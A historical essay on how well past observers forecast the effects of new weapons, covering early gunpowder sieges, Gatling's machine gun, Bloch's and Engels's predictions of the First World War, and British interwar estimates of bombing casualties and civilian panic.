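Guns changed sieges very little in their first century. Early in the fourteenth century, the French writer Pierre Dubois had explained that castles mattered so much in politics because a siege could last a year and cost more than the castle was worth, so strong rulers often accepted bad terms from weaker opponents. When the English besieged Berwick in 1333, their guns knocked down houses inside the town, but the town held out until food ran short. Henry V had many large guns at Rouen, but the city held out for almost six months before hunger forced it to surrender in January 1419.

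Experts could fail to see change coming. In about 1420, a German writer on gunnery assured the defender of a well-equipped castle that he could hold out, "whatever his enemy may attempt", until help came or the besiegers gave up. Within a few years, garrisons in France were surrendering because guns had smashed their walls.

Guns had improved through several small changes. In 1400 the barrel of a large gun was hardly longer than the stone ball it fired, but by 1430 barrels were at least three times as long as the ball was wide. The exploding powder now pushed the ball for longer, so it left the barrel faster, and its energy rises with the square of its speed. A longer barrel could also leak some gas and still work, so gunners no longer had to seal each ball in with wet mud and wait for it to dry. Large guns had fired so slowly that when a gunner hit three targets in one day in 1437, people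 thought he must be in league with the devil, and he had to make a pilgrimage to Rome.

Gunpowder improved as well. Makers learned to mix it wet and dry it into grains, which burned faster than loose powder and whose ingredients did not separate during transport. Some gunners thought the grains were three times as powerful. A new way of smelting iron wasted less ore, and the price of cannon fell by about a third. Harfleur held out against an English siege for more than three months in 1440, but it surrendered to the French in 1449 after seventeen days of bombardment.

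Rogers calls this the Artillery Revolution, and argues that it favoured large states because only they could afford the guns. By 1442 the French crown spent more than twice as much on artillery as on bows, arrows and lances. A king with siege guns could subdue a rebellious province or a small neighbour, tax it, and use the money to buy more guns. Rogers cites an estimate that tax revenue per person in western Europe, after inflation, doubled between 1450 and 1500. In Spain, Ferdinand and Isabella used a train of about 180 guns to take the strongholds of Granada in ten years, after their predecessors had failed for centuries.

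This is the best case for the familiar story, because each step follows from the cost of the guns and the weakness of the walls. But it depended on the walls staying weak. The fifteenth-century architect Francesco di Giorgio Martini wrote that anyone who could balance defence against attack would be "more a god than a human being", but engineers did so within a few decades.

Their solution was to build low, with thick, sloping ramparts behind a wide ditch that gave cannon little to hit. Bastions (platforms that stick out from the wall) let defenders fire along the face of the wall at anyone who reached it. In *The Seven Books on the Art of War* (1520), Machiavelli advised builders to make walls crooked and full of recesses, so that defenders could strike the enemy from the side as well as the front. Sieges became long again as such fortresses spread between the 1520s and the 1540s, after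 about a century in which guns had given attackers the advantage.

### Did guns build the modern state?

The new fortresses did not bring back the independent lord, because they were very expensive too. The military revolution debate among historians is about how far these fortresses and the guns explain the growth of governments.

The idea of a military revolution began with a 1955 lecture by the historian Michael Roberts. He argued that between 1560 and 1660 the Dutch and Swedish armies learned to fight in drilled lines of musketeers. Drill took time, so rulers had to keep soldiers permanently, and the larger armies needed more money, supplies and officials. According to History Today's *Was there a Military Revolution in Early Modern Europe?*, Roberts thought the modern art of war made the modern state possible and necessary.

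Geoffrey Parker moved the emphasis to fortresses. A bastioned town needed a large garrison, and an attacker needed an even larger army to surround it for months. In his 1988 book, Parker argued that guns and fortresses were also a main reason Europeans controlled over a third of the world's land by 1800.

Armies grew. Medieval kings rarely raised more than a few tens of thousands of men, but Spain supported an estimated 200,000 in the 1590s and France perhaps 400,000 a century later. England's government in the 1650s spent about 90 percent of its money on the army and navy. The Spanish crown suspended payment on its debts six times between 1575 and 1653.

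Historians dispute the cause. In a 1990 review, Bert Hall and DeVries challenged Parker's dates and his technological determinism. DeVries describes later critics as well. John Lynn found that fortresses could not explain the growth of the French army, which he attributed to a larger population, a richer economy and the ambitions of the royal family. Jeremy Black thought that the decisive changes came after 1660, and that strong monarchies caused them rather than resulted from them.

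The cost of war before guns supports the critics. Edward I of England spent about £750,000 on war between 1294 and 1298, when his armies had no guns and the crown's ordinary revenue was under £30,000 a year. Kings were already turning to paid soldiers and new taxes. Peifer concludes that gunpowder sped up a process already under way, and that people who credit it with creating the Western state mistake correlation for cause. In *‘Then was then and now is now’*, Tallett and Trim also doubt that any simple model driven by technology is adequate, although they think the demands of war shaped European governments more than anything else did.

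Ayton and Price show that states fighting the same kind of war developed different political systems, which is evidence against the idea that guns forced states into one form. France became an absolute monarchy and a great military power. The Dutch Republic paid for an equally modern army through political institutions that were practically medieval, and England from the 1690s built large forces while keeping its Parliament. Poland-Lithuania kept its nobles' freedoms, failed to keep up militarily, and had ceased to exist by the end of the eighteenth century. These cases fit well with the milder kind of determinism, in which states had to find the money for war or risk destruction, but could raise it in more than one way.

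### Guns outside the army

Much of this debate concerns armies and taxes, and Fletcher thinks it misses how guns changed everyday life. Sixteenth-century Italian states set up militias and held shooting competitions so that citizens could defend their liberty. Farmers then used the guns to hunt and protect livestock, and bandits used them for robbery. As crime rose, travellers asked to carry guns too.

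The wheellock alarmed city magistrates more than any other gun, although Montaigne considered it nearly useless in battle. An ordinary handgun needed a burning cord, which was hard to hide, but an assassin could load a wheellock in advance and keep it under a cloak. In *Introducing “Firearms and the State in Sixteenth-Century Italy”*, Fletcher describes how authorities banned wheellocks, then granted more and more exemptions, especially to men of high rank and their bodyguards. Bologna issued gun licences, and Brescia licensed exports.

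Reason (2026), in a review of Fletcher's book, describes these states as largely failing to curb the changes they had started. By the time people questioned whether guns were any use for self-defence, gunmakers depended on selling them and governments wanted the workshops to stay open in case of war. This is an example of what Collingridge, four centuries later, described as entrenchment. It was not especially hard to foresee that some of the militiamen whom a state taught to shoot would become bandits. But a city that expected an invasion had what Merton would have called an immediate interest in not thinking about it.

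### The same weapon in four other societies

Comparing Europe with other places that had guns is the best check on the familiar story.

China had gunpowder weapons first. Its armies were using fire arrows by the time of the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), and in 1380 the founder of the Ming dynasty wanted one soldier in ten to carry a gun. These weapons did not bring down a class of feudal knights, because China had no such class and was already governed by officials who answered to the emperor. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade considers why the Chinese did not develop huge siege guns as early as Europeans did. One reason he gives is that Chinese cities had earthen walls several times thicker than European ones, so early guns could not break them and gunmakers had little reason to build bigger. Another is that Chinese armies kept pace with Europeans when wars were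 frequent but fell behind during long periods of peace.

The Mamluks fit the familiar story more closely. They came to Egypt as slave soldiers, trained as elite horsemen, and ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250. David Ayalon argued in 1956 that they accepted cannon for sieges but refused to carry handguns, because a gunner had to give up the horsemanship on which a Mamluk's status rested. Their sultans therefore gave handguns to black slaves and other men of low standing. In 1498 the Mamluks attacked one of these units and forced the sultan to disband it. The Ottomans, who had plenty of cannon and handguns, conquered the Mamluks in 1516 and 1517.

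Machiavelli, writing at about the time of these events, thought the Ottoman guns were decisive only because their noise frightened the enemy's horses. Ayalon's critics point out that the last important Mamluk sultan cast cannon in large numbers and raised a new corps of gunners, and that one of his governors deserted him in the decisive battle. If the critics are right, the Mamluks' contempt for guns was only one reason for their defeat.

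The Ottomans also had horsemen who received income from land in return for military service, rather like knights. But they also had the Janissaries, a standing force of slave infantry who belonged to the sultan. Janissaries already fought on foot, so they lost no status by taking up guns. The sultans also hired experts from abroad, including the German and Hungarian gunmakers Mehmed II employed for the siege of Constantinople in 1453. Guns therefore strengthened a government that was already strong. They also caused it trouble later, when peasants hired as musketeers turned to banditry after the state dismissed them.

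Portuguese traders brought handguns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in quantity. At Nagashino in 1575, gunners behind wooden fences broke the charges of an army famous for its cavalry. Guns helped a few warlords unite the country, as the European story would suggest, but the samurai, the warrior class, went on to rule for more than 250 years. The government disarmed many peasants and tightly controlled gunmaking.

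Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) presented Japan as a society that chose to return to the sword, and as a hopeful example for the nuclear age. Later historians have found far more guns in Japan than Perrin's account implies. Lords kept them in their armouries, and farmers used them to scare animals from the fields. Military guns stopped improving mainly because Japan had almost no wars in which to use them. On that reading, peace did more to protect the samurai's position than any dislike of guns.

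### What an observer in 1400 needed to know

A well-travelled merchant in 1400 who wanted to predict the effects of guns might have seen them fired at a siege, where they made a loud noise and broke some roofs.

For France, the merchant lacked a technical fact, that within about thirty years guns would be able to break a castle wall. Even a specialist did not foresee this in 1420. If the merchant had known it, he could have worked out much of the rest. Dubois had already explained that slow sieges protected the weak from the strong, so the merchant could easily have inferred that fast sieges would help whoever could afford the guns. A careful person could have forecast in 1400 that if guns ever broke walls quickly, kings would master their great lords. This would have come true in France and Spain. But to know that small states would get some of their safety back, the merchant would also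 have had to anticipate the bastion. He could hardly have guessed that the Dutch, who did not yet have a state, would pay for modern armies without an absolute king.

A forecaster in 1400 could have made a good forecast for China from what was already visible. The walls were thick, and the emperor's officials already ran the country, so there were few lords' castles for guns to destroy. For Egypt and the Ottoman lands, he should have asked who would carry the guns. The Mamluks took pride in horsemanship and the Janissaries usually fought on foot, which suggests that the Ottoman army would adopt handguns more easily. He could not have foreseen from this that the two states would go to war in 1516, or that a governor would change sides.

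To predict how guns would change Japan, a forecaster would have needed to know that Portuguese ships would bring them in 1543, which warlord would win the civil wars, and that the winner's family would then keep the peace for two and a half centuries, none of which he could have learned by studying guns.

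## The machine gun: Gatling's hope and Bloch's warning

Richard Jordan Gatling of Indianapolis invented the first reliable machine gun and wrote down what he thought it would do to armies. Nobody knows who made the first stirrup or the first gun, or what they expected to result.

Gatling was already a successful inventor of farm machinery when he patented the gun in November 1862, during the American Civil War. A soldier turned a crank to revolve a cluster of barrels, which fired in turn at up to 200 rounds a minute.

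In an 1877 letter to a friend, quoted by HistoryNet, Gatling explained why he invented his gun. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the front and come back wounded, sick or dead, and most of the dead had died of disease. He thought a gun that could "enable one man to do as much battle duty as a hundred" would largely remove the need for large armies, so far fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease.

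He was right about disease, which killed more soldiers than the enemy did in most wars of the period. But the letter is weak evidence of what he was thinking in 1861, because he wrote it about fifteen years after the patent and had spent most of that time selling the gun. *The Development of the Gatling Gun* (American Society of Arms Collectors, 1991) gives another account of how he started, in which his friend Benjamin Harrison, later US president, encouraged him to turn to weapons. Both accounts could be true.

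In 1877 the Gatling Gun Company proposed a different use for the gun, against rioters. After a railway strike led to riots across the country that summer, the company wrote to the president of the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, suggesting that he arm himself before the next riot. The blog post *One Gatling with a full supply of ammunition, can clear a street* (Harry's Place, 2013) reproduces the letter.

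Gatling's 1863 sales brochure is better evidence of a forecast, because he printed it when hardly anyone had used the gun. He argued in it that no troops would stand up to such a weapon, since "men will not fight on such terms of inequality".

### Why the gun did not shrink armies

In 1865 Gatling compared his gun to the mechanical reaper and the sewing machine, according to American Heritage's *1862 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1987). A farmer who buys a reaper needs fewer harvest hands because his field stays the same size. Gatling was wrong to expect the same of armies, because a war can grow and the enemy can buy the gun too.

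Suppose a general needs the firepower of 100,000 riflemen to hold a line. If one man with the new gun can do the work of a hundred riflemen, the general needs only 1,000 men. If disease kills 5 percent of an army each year, deaths from disease fall from 5,000 to 50. Gatling had this reduction in mind, and it holds as long as the task and the enemy stay the same.

Suppose the enemy buys the gun too and keeps all 100,000 men. The enemy then has the firepower of ten million riflemen, and the general who sent 99,000 soldiers home is outgunned by a hundred to one. So the general keeps the 99,000, disease still kills 5,000 on each side, and everyone faces a hundred times as much fire as before. Both countries would be better off if both sent men home, but neither can safely go first.

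No army could give every man a machine gun, but a few would have a similar result. If one soldier in a hundred has a gun that matches the firepower of a hundred riflemen, an army of 100,000 has the firepower of 199,000 riflemen, about double what it had before. A rival can respond by buying guns or raising more men, but it has no reason to discharge soldiers.

The brochure's argument has the same weakness, because the "inequality" disappears once both sides have the gun. Gatling should have noticed this, since his customers over the years included Russia and Turkey, which were at war with each other when he wrote his letter.

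Armies grew much larger after 1870. In *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), Jan Bloch estimated that Germany had no more than half a million men in France during the war of 1870. In August 1914 Germany sent about three million men west by rail, according to Herrmann's *The Great War* (2016). By November 1918 the countries at war had called up about 65 million men. In five months on the Somme in 1916, the British, French and German armies lost about 1.1 million killed, wounded, missing or captured, more than twice the German force in France in 1870.

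This growth owed more to conscription, railways and larger populations than to the machine gun, but the gun did nothing to stop it. On the Western Front, disease did kill fewer soldiers than enemy fire, partly because army medicine had improved and partly because there was so much more fire.

### Where one man did do the work of a hundred

Gatling's calculation worked much better in colonial wars, where the other side usually had no machine guns and could not easily get them. American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun* reports that a single Gatling cut down 473 Zulus in a few minutes in 1879. Three years later, 370 British troops with a few Gatlings held Alexandria for four days against thousands of rioters and Egyptian soldiers.

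Small forces really were replacing large ones, but this made conquest easier and did not make war rarer. A government that would have hesitated to send 20,000 men overseas could send 2,000. Gatling did not mention empire in his letter, although by 1877 British troops had taken his guns to west Africa and the United States Army had used them against the Cheyenne.

Even here, the machine gun can easily get too much credit. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army with Maxim guns, which loaded and fired automatically, destroyed a Sudanese army. But Bloch thought the ordinary soldier's magazine rifle had decided the battle, and the journalist who interviewed him quoted the British general Lord Wolseley to the same effect. The early guns were also heavy. Custer left his Gatlings behind before the Little Bighorn in 1876, partly because he thought they would slow him down in rough country.

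Towards the end of his life Gatling sometimes said he regretted the invention, because it had not deterred war as he had hoped.

### Nobel, Maxim and the Wrights

Other inventors hoped that their weapons would end war altogether. Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, is supposed to have told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner, "My factories may put an end to war sooner than your congresses." He said that civilised nations would recoil and dismiss their troops on the day two army corps could annihilate each other in a second.

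Peter Nobel, a descendant of Alfred's brother, writes in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize* (2001) only that Alfred "is said to have" told Suttner this when they met in Zurich in 1892. The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* gives a slightly different version as part of a letter. The exact words are therefore doubtful, but Peter Nobel finds the same belief in deterrence throughout Alfred's correspondence with Suttner.

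The First World War did not quite refute Nobel, because no weapon of 1914 could destroy an army corps in a second. The hope returned with nuclear weapons, which came much closer to meeting his condition. Nobel's own work contributed to the fighting in the First World War. In 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, an almost smokeless powder, and smokeless powder helped riflemen in trenches stay hidden while they shot at anyone who approached.

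Writers often credit Hiram Maxim, who invented the Maxim gun in 1884, with saying that it would make war impossible. They usually cite no date or document for the remark, so it should not count for or against him.

Orville Wright's claim is better documented, but it is a late recollection. In a letter of June 1917, which appears in Futility Closet's *Forward and Back* (2015), he wrote that he and his brother Wilbur had thought their aeroplane "would make further wars practically impossible". They expected governments to see that surprise attacks could no longer succeed, and thought no country would attack an equal if it could win only by wearing the other down.

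This recollection was written in the middle of a world war, more than a decade after the events it describes. Documents from the time show that the brothers were also trying to sell the machine to armies. In January 1905 they offered it to the American government through a congressman (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *The First Airplane Offer*, 2002). That May, Chanute congratulated them on being ready to supply a flying machine "for use in war at once" (*Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, 1905).

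Wright was partly right about the military effect. Airmen made it harder to hide an army's movements, and the war became one of attrition, but the governments fought it anyway. Ten days after the letter, a newspaper carried his new prediction that 10,000 American aeroplanes would end the war within ten weeks (reprinted in Sunday Magazine's *Orville Wright Says 10,000 Airplanes Would End the War Within Ten Weeks*). The war lasted another sixteen months, although the United States never had nearly that many aircraft at the front.

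### Bloch's war of entrenchments

Jan Bloch was a Warsaw banker who had made his fortune building railways in the Russian Empire, some of them for military use. According to a biographer whom Herrmann quotes, Bloch became interested in war when he asked, on behalf of the city's merchants, to see the plans for protecting Warsaw. He was dismayed to find that they dealt almost entirely with military matters and ignored how the inhabitants would eat, leave or get medical care.

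Bloch studied the subject for eight years and published six volumes in Russian in 1898. An English abridgement appeared in 1899 with a long interview by the journalist W. T. Stead, in which Bloch argued that the rifle could lead to the fall of governments.

Bloch began with the path of a bullet. A rifleman of 1870 who wanted to hit a distant man had to aim high, and the bullet passed over the heads of everyone in between. The new rifles fired almost flat, so a bullet could hit anyone in its path for about 660 yards. Soldiers could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870, and with smokeless powder the enemy could not see where the shots came from. Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench would hit 336 out of 400 attackers crossing 300 yards of open ground.

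Bloch concluded from this that "everybody will be entrenched in the next war". Generals would attack at first, with terrible slaughter, and then find that they could not get troops to carry an attack through. The two armies would face each other across a strip of ground where nobody could survive.

The outcome would then depend on supplies. Bloch expected a war between the two European alliances to put about ten million men under arms. Keeping them in the field would cost £4 million a day, or £1.46 billion a year, more than the combined cost of all the wars in Europe from Waterloo to 1878. Germany grew only enough grain for about nine months of the year, and mobilisation would take half of its strongest farm workers. He predicted that the war would end in famine, bankruptcy and "the break-up of the whole social organisation".

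Bloch limited his forecast to wars between great powers, not colonial campaigns, so the battle of Omdurman was not evidence against it. The Russian war ministry's experts found some mistakes in his book but recommended it for staff officers. Delbrück also thought its descriptions of battle were realistic. But according to Herrmann, most senior generals did not take Bloch seriously.

### Engels's falling crowns

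In December 1887, eleven years before Bloch's book, Karl Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels made a shorter forecast in *Introduction to Sigismund Borkheim's Pamphlet, In Memory of the German Blood-and-Thunder Patriots*. He predicted that Germany's next war would be a world war. Eight to ten million soldiers would fight, and three or four years of it would do as much damage as the Thirty Years' War had done in Germany in the seventeenth century. Famine, disease and bankruptcy would follow, and "crowns will roll into the gutters by the dozen". He thought it impossible to foresee who would win, and was certain only of general exhaustion, which would create the conditions for the victory of the working class.

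The table compares the main predictions of both men with what happened.

| Prediction | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Armies dig in and frontal attacks fail | Bloch | Right for most of the war in the west; armies in the east moved much more |
| The war lasts at least two years, or three to four | Bloch; Engels | It lasted four years and three months |
| About ten million soldiers take part | Both | Far too low for the war as a whole |
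| Hunger, not battle, decides the war | Bloch | Half right; hunger weakened Germany and Austria-Hungary, but Germany was also losing in the field |
| Monarchies collapse | Engels; less directly Bloch | The Russian, German and Austrian emperors fell, with some twenty lesser German rulers; the Ottoman sultan followed in 1922 |
| Russia endures better than its neighbours | Bloch | Wrong; it had two revolutions in 1917 and left the war first among the great powers |
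| Armies do not run short of ammunition | Bloch | Wrong; several were short of shells within months |
| The workers' victory is achieved or inevitable | Engels | A party claiming to rule for the workers took power in Russia, but similar risings failed in Germany and Hungary |

This is an impressive record for predictions made 16 and 27 years before the event. Both men published them in enough detail that they could have been proved wrong.

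Bloch's worst mistake was to say that there would be no such war. When Stead pressed him, he explained that war was impossible "except at the price of suicide", which sounds like a prediction of what war would do. But he also said plainly, "There will be no war in the future." The fairest reading is that he made two forecasts, a wrong one about whether governments would fight and a mostly right one about what would happen if they did.

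Bloch's mistake about Russia is stranger, because he had the information to avoid it. He reasoned that a country exporting four million tons of grain a year could not starve, yet he had told Stead that mobilisation would disrupt the railways and that even Russia would have trouble getting food to its industrial towns. In early 1917 Russia still had grain, but too little of it reached Petrograd, where bread shortages helped start the revolution.

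Bloch also thought that modern Europeans were too nervous and too used to city life to bear a long war, and that one or two massacres would persuade commanders to stop attacking. Soldiers and civilians put up with far more than he expected.

Bloch and Engels are famous partly because they were right, so their other predictions need checking too. Bloch's book contains too many correct predictions for luck to explain them all. Engels's predictions need a closer look because his admirers have usually quoted only the best passage, as Lenin did in June 1918.

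Ten years before that passage, Engels had declared in *Anti-Dühring* that weapons for land warfare were so good that no further revolutionary progress was possible. Smokeless powder and a self-loading gun appeared within a decade, and tanks and bombers followed. He also wrote that military spending would ruin the continental powers "within a few years", but it did not.

### What the inventors left out

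Engels's bad technical forecast did little harm to his social one because he did not derive the social forecast from a weapon. In 1877 he pointed out that the war of 1870 had forced every continental power to copy Prussia's system of military service, and that competition between them would keep increasing the number of soldiers and the cost. In 1887 he added that alliances would turn a German war into a European one, and doubted that Germany would again have such unity of command or such reliable supplies. All this was visible at the time and would have been true even if rifles had never improved again. Engels also knew something about armies. *Technology, Warfare and the Growth of the State* notes that he had served as a volunteer in the Prussian artillery.

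Bloch started from the rifle, but he assumed both sides would have it. He used recent wars as evidence. In 1877, the year of Gatling's letter, improvised earthworks at Plevna in Bulgaria held up the Russian army for months, and Bloch expected every frontier in Europe to become a network of similar but stronger defences. Gatling had a closer example. A few of his own guns served at the siege of Petersburg in 1864 and 1865, where two American armies faced each other from trenches for more than nine months.

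The inventors mostly asked what one army could do with the new weapon, while Bloch and Engels asked what would happen when both armies had it, and who would feed them. Governments could have asked these questions too. Bloch told Stead that a French minister, Burdeau, had appointed a committee of economists to work out how the population would get its bread in wartime. The military authorities objected, and the inquiry stopped.

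All of these men had something to gain from being believed, and their mistakes tended to favour what they wanted. Gatling was selling guns and thought they would save lives. Engels wanted a workers' revolution and said the conditions for it were certain to arise. Bloch wanted peace and feared that arms spending would bring on a socialist revolution, so he was too ready to believe governments would see the danger and stop.

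On that last point Bloch was no better than Nobel or Wright. He understood far better than they did how much harm a great war would do, but like them he assumed that rulers who foresaw the harm would refuse to go to war, whereas Engels expected the rulers to fight.

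## The bomber and the expected collapse of cities

Most senior generals had ignored Bloch's warning about the rifle, but between the world wars British ministers and officials took a similar warning about aircraft very seriously. They expected German bombers to wreck London in the first weeks of the next war and Londoners to panic. They wrote down numbers years in advance, so their forecast is unusually easy to check.

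Richard Titmuss did much of the checking in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), an official history for which he read thousands of government papers.

### Fifty casualties per ton

In his first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss traces the casualty forecast to the First World War. German aircraft and airships dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, 1,413 of them fatal, or 16 casualties per ton. The ratio was higher in crowded London, at 52 per ton in sixteen night raids and 121 in two day raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the planners of the Royal Air Force, decided it was fair to assume 50 casualties per ton in densely populated areas, a third of them fatal.

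The next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, lists the flaws in this number. The Air Staff had divided 1,088 casualties from the night raids by 21 tons of bombs, but the official history of the air war later put the tonnage at about 24.5. Britain's own anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter caused 28. Excluding those 158 casualties and using the later tonnage gives a ratio of about 38 casualties per ton. Of the remaining 930 casualties, 123 came from a single disaster at a printing works.

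Even a sound ratio would not have stayed constant through a long attack, because each ton of bombs would have fallen among fewer people as residents fled, died or went to hospital.

Planners kept the ratio anyway and raised the tonnage. The worst raid of the First World War had dropped three tons of bombs on London. The table shows the later tonnage estimates multiplied by fifty.

| Year of estimate | Bombs expected in a day | Casualties at fifty per ton |
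|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 tons on the first day, then less | 5,000 |
| 1934 | up to 150 tons | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 tons | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 tons | 35,000 |

The 1937 estimate assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers by the spring of 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day. The Air Staff subtracted a third for raids on France and more for bad weather, losses and British defences. It also allowed for an opening blow of 3,500 tons in 24 hours.

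By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of fifty casualties per ton of bombs came from, but they went on using it. That year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that a sixty-day attack might kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At that rate, this implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day. The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. Coffins would have required 20 million square feet of timber a month, so the Home Office considered using mass graves and lime. In April 1939 local authorities received a million burial forms.

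Officials could check the multiplier against data from the Spanish Civil War. In March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona, and the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department raised its own multiplier to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after first using that figure, the Home Office received data for almost the whole war, covering 730 tons of bombs. The rate was only 17.2 casualties per ton, very close to what British cities later experienced. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the other ministries ever saw this figure or what anyone made of it.

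### The expected panic

There was even less evidence for the forecast of panic. In the winter of 1917–18, more than 100,000 Londoners a night had sheltered in underground stations, and once as many as 300,000. *Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016) reports that the Committee of Imperial Defence took this as a lack of resolve, but the committee could just as easily have taken it as good sense.

In 1924 the first committee on air raid precautions predicted that the effect on morale would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical damage. Sir Hugh Trenchard, who led the Air Staff in the 1920s, put the ratio at 20 to 1. Historians agree that he had no basis for that figure (Burney, 2012, *War on fear*).

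Other planners estimated what they would need to control a panic. In 1931 an evacuation committee proposed a police cordon around London to prevent "a disorderly general flight". Churchill told Parliament in 1934 that bombing would drive at least three or four million people into the open country. From late 1937 the head of London's police asked for some 17,000 regular troops, as well as 20,000 reserve constables, to control the exodus and guard the stations.

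In 1938, eighteen mental health experts told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated from the government's casualty estimates that this meant 3–4 million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions in six months. The experts reasoned largely from soldiers who had broken down in the First World War. They thought civilians would do worse because they had no uniform, training or discipline to help them cope.

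Again, there was better evidence from Spain. In May 1939 Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, told the ministry that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness. Titmuss found almost no evidence in the files that the fear of collapse was based on more than "instinctive opinion".

### Working the sum

Titmuss's appendix *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* gives a total of about 71,000 metric tons, including flying bombs and rockets. The formula of fifty casualties per ton would give 3.55 million dead and injured. The actual number was about 295,000, or about a twelfth of that, according to his chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*. Of these, 60,000 people died, 86,000 were seriously injured and 149,000 were slightly injured.

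That comparison is a little unfair to the Air Staff, who meant the multiplier for crowded cities, whereas many bombs fell on small towns and open country. London is a better test. By the Air Staff's formula, the roughly 12,200 tons that fell on the London region should have caused 611,000 casualties. The tables in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* add up to about 169,000, so the formula overestimated London's casualties by a factor of 3.6.

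All these totals are estimates. Many slight injuries went unrecorded, so the casualty count is too low. But German claims imply that aircraft dropped 174,000 tons on Britain, and if that is true, each ton did even less harm.

The forecast combined separate errors about tonnage, casualties per ton and behaviour. On tonnage, planners were mainly wrong about how quickly the bombs would be dropped. They expected nearly 10,000 tons to fall on London in the first fortnight, but piloted aircraft dropped less than that on the city in the whole war. About 35,000 tons fell across the country in 1940, close to the 36,000 implied by the sixty-day forecast. Those bombs caused about 108,000 casualties instead of the predicted 1.8 million.

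In large cities, each ton of bombs killed or injured between 15 and 20 people, so the multiplier of fifty was about three times too high. Titmuss attributes the error partly to uncritical use of the 1917–18 figures and a lack of research into high explosives. Casualties also varied with population density. In early 1941, they ranged from about three per ton in the emptiest parts of the London region to about twenty in the most crowded.

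Planners underestimated the damage to houses. In London and other large cities, an average ton of bombs destroyed ten houses and damaged another 105, leaving 35 people permanently homeless and 80 temporarily so. By June 1941, about 2.25 million people had lost their homes at least temporarily. The government had prepared for vast numbers of dead, wounded and hysterical people, but it had given little thought to calm, unhurt people with nowhere to sleep.

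Later forecasters also overlooked homelessness. In June 1940 the scientists J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood forecast what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. A government publication later said that the raid on the city had "exactly confirmed" their forecast. Titmuss points out that 330 bombers took part, that they dropped half the forecast number of bombs, and that Bernal and Garwood had not mentioned homelessness.

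### Morale and hidden distress

The expected mass panic did not happen. In *Argument of Strain*, Titmuss reports that fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids than before. The suicide rate among women in England and Wales was a fifth lower in 1941 than in the mid-1930s, and convictions for drunkenness fell by about half between 1939 and 1942. In a sample of over 28,000 psychiatric clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, doctors linked only about 3 percent to air raids.

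Some of this evidence is weak. Suicide rates usually fall in wartime, and in the First World War they fell even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Convictions for drunkenness depend on how many young men are away in the forces.

How people behaved is more convincing evidence. After a raid, workers stayed at home mainly if bombs had damaged their houses, and those who had lost a house for good missed about six days of work. No more than one Londoner in seven ever spent the night in a tube station or public shelter, and in November 1940 six in ten slept in their own homes. In Hull, Plymouth and Merseyside, thousands of people walked out to the countryside every evening, which alarmed officials. But unless their houses were badly damaged, these "trekkers" missed no more work than people who slept at home.

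Historians disagree about how much distress the official figures missed. Jones cites Angus Calder, who saw signs of fear "bordering on panic" in 1940, and Clive Ponting, who thought the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and censorship than to reality. At the time, Tom Harrisson of the social survey organisation Mass-Observation argued that traumatised people went to bed and stayed there without seeing a doctor. A psychiatrist at a London hospital saw more patients with unexplained physical symptoms, and a doctor near Bristol saw more indigestion. In *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, Durodie, Jones and colleagues find little evidence that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, but leave open whether conditions such as indigestion became more common.

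There were also reasons not to report distress, or not to look for it. Burney describes a 1939 law that paid compensation only for injuries with a physical cause. A railway guard suffering from shock got nothing because the nearest bomb had exploded 350 yards away. The Ministry of Pensions believed that asking people about neurosis would create more of it. The anatomist Solly Zuckerman, who ran the main survey of morale in Hull, therefore had to present it as a study of behaviour, and his interviewers did not ask people how frightened they had been. In 1942 the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis found no significant rise in mental illness, but his report was meant to convince the American government that Britain had not lost its resolve. A year later he warned that the harm might appear after the war.

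The statistics therefore probably undercount distress. But three or four million cases of acute panic and hysteria could hardly have gone unnoticed, because people in that state would not have kept turning up for work.

British leaders applied the forecast to Germany even though it had failed in Britain. In April 1942 Zuckerman and Bernal reported no evidence of a breakdown of morale in Hull or Birmingham. They added that bringing the life and work of a town to a complete halt would probably take raids about five times heavier than any so far. Their drafts had left that number blank. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had seen some of the findings by March, when he told Churchill that there were "signs of strain" in Hull and that heavier raids would break the spirit of the German people. Zuckerman later protested that this was the reverse of what the survey had found. Historians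 still argue over whether Cherwell's advice was decisive, but it came at a crucial point in the debate about bombing German cities.

### Munich, evacuation and shelters

At Munich in September 1938, Britain and France agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Churchill, who opposed the agreement, wrote that any minister considering a quarrel with Hitler had to picture "frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter" in London. He published this ten years later, but the planning papers show that officials did expect such scenes.

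It is much harder to show that the forecast changed the decision. Britain also had a small army and was reluctant to go to war over Czechoslovakia, so ministers might still have signed if the Air Staff had told them to expect 17 casualties per ton.

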